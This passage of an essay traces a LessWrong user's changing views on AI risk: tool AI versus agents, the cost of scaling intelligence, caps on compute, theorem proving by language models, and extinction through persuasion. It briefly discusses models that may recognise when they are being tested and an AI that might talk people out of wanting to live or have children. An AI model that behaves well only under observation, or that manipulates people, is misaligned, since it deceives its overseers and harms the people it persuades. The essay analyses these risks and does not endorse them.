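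shminux liked this, partly because it made less use of an external world that the agent can never see directly, but suggested a stronger restriction. The agent's calculations should be *efficiently* computable, because the agent has to carry them out itself and is not "some theoretical AIXI". Demski replied that this was very much what he was thinking. His post admits that working out the expectations can become extremely difficult if the agent starts with complicated beliefs, and a later reviewer doubted that they would often be computable at all when the underlying function was not.

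A problem can be computable and still take far too long to solve. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each step and plans fifty steps ahead would have to compare 10⁵⁰ sequences to consider them all, which would take longer than the stars will burn. Real agents must therefore use shortcuts, and shortcuts produce errors, so a proof about what the idealized agent AIXI would do is weak evidence about any machine that engineers can build.

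It is less clear how much this objection weakens the case for doom. Chess programs beat every human even though perfect play, while computable in principle, is far out of reach in practice. Yudkowsky's argument requires only an AI that is much better than people at the things that matter in a conflict, which is far less than AIXI. The objection counts against arguments that apply conclusions about ideal agents directly to real ones, for instance by assuming that a more capable AI must also be more single-minded.

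### Tool AI and the arrival of agents

Many of these worries would matter less if an AI did not have to be an agent, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then the Singularity Institute. *Tools versus agents* quotes definitions in which agents and *tool AIs* both calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool AI explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Tool AI*, Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which works out a route but leaves the driving to someone else. If asked how to prevent human suffering, a tool AI might list both killing everyone and curing all diseases, and the user would pick the second.

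Yudkowsky replied that year that this was harder than it sounded. A tool that summarizes a complicated plan must choose which consequences to mention, so its designers would still have to get it to understand what people care about. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) quotes an economic argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, who expected tools to be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act on their own and learn from the results. Companies would therefore have good reason to turn their tools into agents, whatever they thought of the risk.

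Language models had made Karnofsky's idea look better by the time shminux returned to it. In comments probably from late 2024, judging by their place in the comment list, shminux said that "we basically got AGI", though without the creativity of the best humans, and that it was a tool AI of Karnofsky's kind. shminux agreed with another commenter that the models had "general world understanding but not agency", and thought they were much more useful than Gwern or Yudkowsky had expected. shminux suggested that "General Tool" might be the right name for them. shminux also asked which wrong assumptions had led people to expect tools to turn themselves into agents fairly quickly, or whether AI had simply not reached the level at which foom happens.

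This was a fair description of most language models in 2024, but it soon became outdated. In October 2025, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) described Anthropic's new Sonnet 4.5 as excellent at coding and at long agentic tasks. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he had a reason to praise the model, and users disagreed. A commenter under *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* had tried that year's models on mathematics and programming and found them disappointing in this same respect, with little agency or "actual understanding". By December 2026 that complaint was much harder to support. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers run them in large teams.

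In April 2023, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that AI was heading by default toward agents, and that he would count himself very wrong if, after five years without a coordinated slowdown, the best systems were still basically autocomplete. He was right about the direction, and the best systems were well past autocomplete in less than four years.

shminux's question about the failed assumption still has some force, because the tools did not turn into agents on their own. General understanding came first, largely from training on text, and then companies worked hard to add agency. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the second part in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they write that laboratories are making AIs agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. Gwern's economic argument has therefore held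 up better than any expectation that tools would change spontaneously. Karnofsky may have been right that agents were unnecessary, but companies had strong reasons to build them anyway.

Karnofsky's distinction also leaves out whether an agent has goals of its own, which matters for the risk. A model that spends a day writing, running and repairing code is an agent by that definition, since it carries out its own plans, but it may have no goal beyond the task someone gave it. It is much harder to establish whether today's agents have their own goals than whether they can work alone for a day. Clark noted that Sonnet 4.5 showed far more signs of situational awareness than earlier models and sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. If a model can tell what it is and when people are testing it, its good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere, so its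 goals are even harder to establish.

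## The cost of intelligence and how shminux's expectations changed after 2022

shminux has at times hoped that nobody will be able to afford to build an AI too capable for people to control, in which case an AI's goals would matter much less. The hope comes from an older post about human learning, *Learning is (Asymptotically) Computationally Inefficient, Choose Your Exponents Wisely*, which mostly gives advice on what skills are worth a person's time.

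### Why learning might get exponentially harder

A beginner at mathematics, music or basketball usually improves roughly in proportion to effort, but after a while the same progress takes more work. shminux conjectured that the effort needed grows at least exponentially with how much a person has already learned, so eventually the next theorem or piano piece would take longer than a lifetime. shminux called this speculation from personal observation and had not searched the literature.

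Exponential growth also turns small differences in aptitude into enormous differences in effort. Suppose that each new unit of material doubles the total effort for one student and triples it for another. After ten units, the first student's effort has grown about 1,000-fold and the second's about 59,000-fold. shminux concluded that people who want to work on alignment but are not good at mathematics will run out of time, money and patience before they can make up for it by trying hard. shminux suggested that colleagues rarely differ that much because people in the same line of work tend to have similar aptitudes and most stop learning before the effort starts to rise steeply.

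Readers doubted that one curve fits every subject. One commenter had found at least four kinds of formula for learning curves, including an S-curve, in which slow early progress gives way to a breakthrough and then a plateau. Another objection drew on the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that very talented students sometimes fall behind less talented ones, because they meet their first real difficulty late and have not learned the patience to deal with it. If effort diverged exponentially with aptitude, the less talented students should never catch up.

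Another commenter had found that mathematics as a whole gets easier as one learns more of it, and thought shminux's claim more plausible for a single branch such as probability theory. This is the most important objection for AI. Someone who understands exponential growth from compound interest has much less to learn when it turns up in an epidemic. A good general idea makes later learning easier, so the outcome depends on whether the learner keeps finding such ideas. shminux had allowed for some help from them, but expected the exponential growth in difficulty to outweigh it eventually.

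### Whether a superintelligence would cost too much

In a comment probably from 2024, shminux applied the conjecture to machines. If it holds for them, a model's size or power consumption must grow exponentially with its intelligence. shminux proposed measuring intelligence by the score on some benchmark that models had not yet maxed out, and asked whether the previous three years of progress confirmed the pattern. If they did, there might be some reason for optimism "that we are not all gonna die", because a superintelligence that no one could hope to control would need so many resources that ordinary humans might have to settle the reachable universe before anyone could build it.

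Exponential costs do rise that quickly. A one-gigawatt data center uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. If each step up in intelligence doubled the power it needed, the data center would use more than humanity does now after fifteen steps, and more than the Sun gives off after about sixty.

But nobody knows how many steps separate today's AI from one that people couldn't control. If it's only three, that AI would need eight gigawatts, and the exponential growth in power wouldn't prevent it from being built. Human brains also suggest that greater intelligence may not require much more power, since they all run on about twenty watts, including those of great physicists. shminux's original post allows for this by giving each person a different exponent, and a well-designed machine might have a lower one than any human.

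shminux later answered the question about the evidence. Going by the benchmark results that the research group Epoch AI collects, capability seemed to grow roughly as the fourth root of model size. The original conjecture implies something much slower, because if effort is exponential in what one learns, then what one learns is only the logarithm of the effort. shminux still thought the logarithm might be right for humans.

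The two rules require very different increases in size. Under a fourth root, doubling a model's capability takes 16 times the size, because 2⁴ is 16. Under a logarithm, it takes the square of the size. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would need 16 trillion under the fourth root and a trillion trillion under the logarithm. To become ten times as capable, it would need 10,000 times as many parameters under the fourth root. Under the logarithm it would need 10¹²⁰ parameters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

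The squaring assumes that a model with one parameter has no capability. If capability is zero at a million parameters instead, doubling the model's capability takes a million times as many parameters. That is still hopeless, whereas a rich industry can plan for a factor of 16. If developers made their models 16 times larger every few years, capability would double each time under the fourth root but grow by only a fixed amount each time under the logarithm.

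Developers also usually train larger models on more text. If the text grows in proportion to the model's size, the computation grows with the square of that size, so doubling capability would take 256 times the computation. That is a large increase, but it would require nowhere near the resources of a galaxy.

The fourth root is only a rough impression. shminux gave no calculation, and benchmark scores are an awkward measure of capability, since a model that already gets 60% of the answers right cannot double its score. Developers also improved their data and training methods during those years, so a curve that relates scores to size alone overstates the effect of size. This is not reassuring, because it means capability can also rise without any increase in size. shminux did not say how the revision affected the earlier optimism, but it seems to remove most of the basis for that optimism.

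### Whether limits on computing power are dangerous

By then shminux had published a post that treats scarce resources as a threat instead of a protection. *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger*, from late 2024, starts from the ideas that intelligence is roughly the ability to form abstract models of the world and that abstraction is a kind of compression. An astronomer could store a century of planetary positions in a huge table, or store the laws of motion and a few starting values and calculate the positions when needed. The laws and starting values take up far less space, but the calculated positions are slightly inaccurate.

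Finding such laws is hard, and shminux thinks a creature or company that can grow will do that instead. Elephants have larger brains than apes but are apparently less intelligent. In what shminux calls a "just so story", walking upright limited the width of human hips, which limited the size of babies' heads, so our ancestors had to get more out of the brains they had. Developers have likewise made language models larger and trained them for longer. Computing power is expensive, but it isn't a hard limit. If it were, developers would have to look for better abstractions, which might take models from "rule interpolation" to "rule invention". (shminux takes the first phrase from the AI researcher François Chollet, who has long argued that language models recombine patterns from their training and cannot discover new ones.) Once models can invent rules, shminux expects something like the foom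 Yudkowsky has warned about.

Biology supports this only weakly. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', so our ancestors' brains grew as well as becoming more efficient, and mice have very tight limits on brain size but never developed theoretical reasoning. In what seem to be replies to readers of the post, shminux accepted that growth will eventually lead to abstraction too, but expected developers to take any easier option first. shminux also refined the claim, saying that new abstractions at the existing level are probably not very hard, whereas going up a level amounts to inventing a new way of compressing knowledge.

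shminux's example of a hard limit was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed. According to the passage from Wikipedia in the post, the bill "covers" models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly four months for that. But the figure is a threshold and not a cap. Developers could have built larger models if they took certain safety precautions, such as being able to shut the model down. Some might have stayed just below the line to avoid the trouble, but for a company already spending $100 million on a model, the precautions would have been one more cost, and shminux's own argument is that costs are not enough.

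Yudkowsky and others want governments to stop the largest training runs, which would put a real cap on computing power. Suppose that without a cap, developers quadruple their computing power every year and double what they get out of each unit of it, an eightfold gain overall. With a cap, their methods would have to improve eightfold a year, instead of twofold, to keep the same pace. Scarcity would have to make researchers much more inventive, and they already have good reason to look for savings, since a company that halves the cost of training can train twice as much.

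The danger would be greater if the cap failed. Years of work on efficiency would have produced methods untested at full scale, and the first developer to break the rules could make a very large jump. Regulators would also have more trouble tracking dangerous AI that runs on modest hardware. So a cap would probably delay foom while it held, but might make the eventual rise more abrupt.

LessWrong users had discussed a similar worry in June 2023, in the comments on *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*. The post itself is about government incompetence, and predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as small updates of old ones to avoid recertification, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX 8. One commenter was more worried that regulation would get more people thinking about clever engineering tricks. Another answered that the tricks were coming anyway,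 and that regulation might at least provide some breathing room. Several others thought that even bad regulation would slow development by making it more expensive.

### The premise that models only interpolate

The compute-limits post also depends on shminux's judgment of what language models could do in 2024. shminux thought that they could not yet invent rules, and that even the next few generations would probably fall short of the most capable humans at abstraction.

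shminux had been less sure of this in the spring of 2023. *do llms dream of emergent sheep* starts from the oddity that language models were bad at arithmetic despite all the correct arithmetic in their training data. Like people, they seemed to have a quick, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, unreliable one, and giving them a calculator helped only until somebody took it away. shminux wondered whether this meant a "ceiling" on reasoning, so that models of that kind would not write better code than humans, prove theorems or discover laws of nature, and admitted to being "quite confused". A commenter blamed the training method. A network that learns to predict human text, and can take only a limited number of steps in a row, will find hard what people find hard, but an AI that could choose its own thinking strategies well would be much better at multiplication than a human.

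The commenter was closer to the truth. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 on a list of open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the solution was from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume containing the most beautiful proof of every theorem. Later that year, AI systems settled much more famous problems. If theorem proving has a ceiling, it is well above where shminux feared or hoped it was.

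One can still call these proofs interpolation, since a new proof usually combines known techniques and the word has no precise meaning here. But then interpolation is enough for first-rate mathematical research, and it matters much less whether a model ever gets beyond it. If the proofs instead count as rule invention, AI reached it while developers were free to build models as large as they could pay for. Either way, the argument that hard limits on model size are the particular danger looks weaker than it did in 2024.

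### Extinction by persuasion

shminux thinks the most likely route to extinction is a gradual loss of the wish to live or to have children, which involves neither foom nor a shortage of chips. This route depends on the human mind being what shminux calls "infinitely hackable". shminux's standard example of such hacking is the Abrahamic religions. The examples from LessWrong are Yudkowsky's essays and his long Harry Potter story, which have persuaded many of the site's users to take AI risk seriously.

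When someone apparently asked whether an AI would spread the lethal ideas on purpose, shminux said it could be intentional, accidental or something else.

Another reader seems to have objected that human minds differ, so what destroys one person's will to live leaves another unmoved. shminux conceded that this was "a bit of a defense" but suspected that people are similar enough for at least a few "universal hacks" to exist.

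The argument depends heavily on the word "universal". If every generation had half as many children as it needed to replace itself, eight billion people would die out in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Extinction within decades would require nearly everyone to stop having children. If the idea failed to persuade just one person in a thousand, eight million people would remain, and their children would probably inherit or learn some of their resistance. After many centuries, the Abrahamic religions have reached only a little over half of humanity, and they generally encourage people to have children.

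An AI that talked to everyone separately would not need a universal hack, because it could find a different argument for each person. That makes the scenario more plausible, but mainly if something is deliberately trying to cause it. An accident would more likely shrink the population greatly than eliminate it, though that might still be a large enough catastrophe to count toward p(doom).

Yudkowsky's "only one chance" doesn't apply to this scenario, because the decline would take decades. People would have time to notice falling birth rates and respond, unless the idea also persuaded them that there was nothing to respond to. But solving alignment might not prevent the decline, because every AI involved could be doing just what its user asked.

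### The record in order

shminux has not said outright how these views fit together or which replaced which. Most of the comments can only be placed by their order, and some of the dates below are estimates.

| Date | shminux's statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2023 | Language models may have a ceiling on reasoning | Capability |
| April 2023 | 10%, 50% and 90% are all "not unreasonable" | Probability |
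| June 2023 | Very low and very high estimates both lack humility | Probability |
| Probably 2024 | Exponential costs would be a reason for some optimism | Probability, if the conjecture holds |
| Probably 2024 | Extinction would most likely come through persuasion | Route |
| Probably late 2024 | AI has arrived as a tool, and foom may simply not be near yet | Route |
| Late 2024 | Hard limits on computing power could lead to foom | Route |
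| Late 2024 or after | Capability grows as about the fourth root of size | Capability |

There is no good baseline from before 2022, because no p(doom) estimate by shminux from that period has been found. In 2019 and 2020 shminux discussed whether anyone could define human preferences and what a real agent could compute, but did not estimate the danger numerically. A "50/100" in one of shminux's comments answers a question unrelated to AI.

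The record therefore doesn't show that shminux came to think extinction more or less likely. The range in the comments under *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* is wide enough to be consistent with everything that came later, including the optimism about costs and the loss of the main reason for it. shminux's June 2023 remark in the discussion of regulation only repeats the position of the April post.

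Expectations about capability did change. In 2023 shminux wondered whether language models would ever code better than people. In a later comment, Shmi expected language models to replace all the software between a person and the machine, including operating systems, fixed menus and programming languages, and thought the models were already nearly good enough. That has not happened so far, and AI now writes enormous amounts of code in ordinary programming languages.

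The route to catastrophe that shminux expected also changed, or at least became more specific. The 2023 post is about other people's confidence and doesn't describe a catastrophe. The later comments and the compute-limits post describe two, a slow loss of the will to live and a sudden rise in capability. Shminux calls the first the most likely. The second depends on compute limits that did not exist. The compute-limits post ends with a third danger, misuse, which requires neither of these. Shminux wrote that people were already "well into the misuse danger zone" and were going deeper fast.
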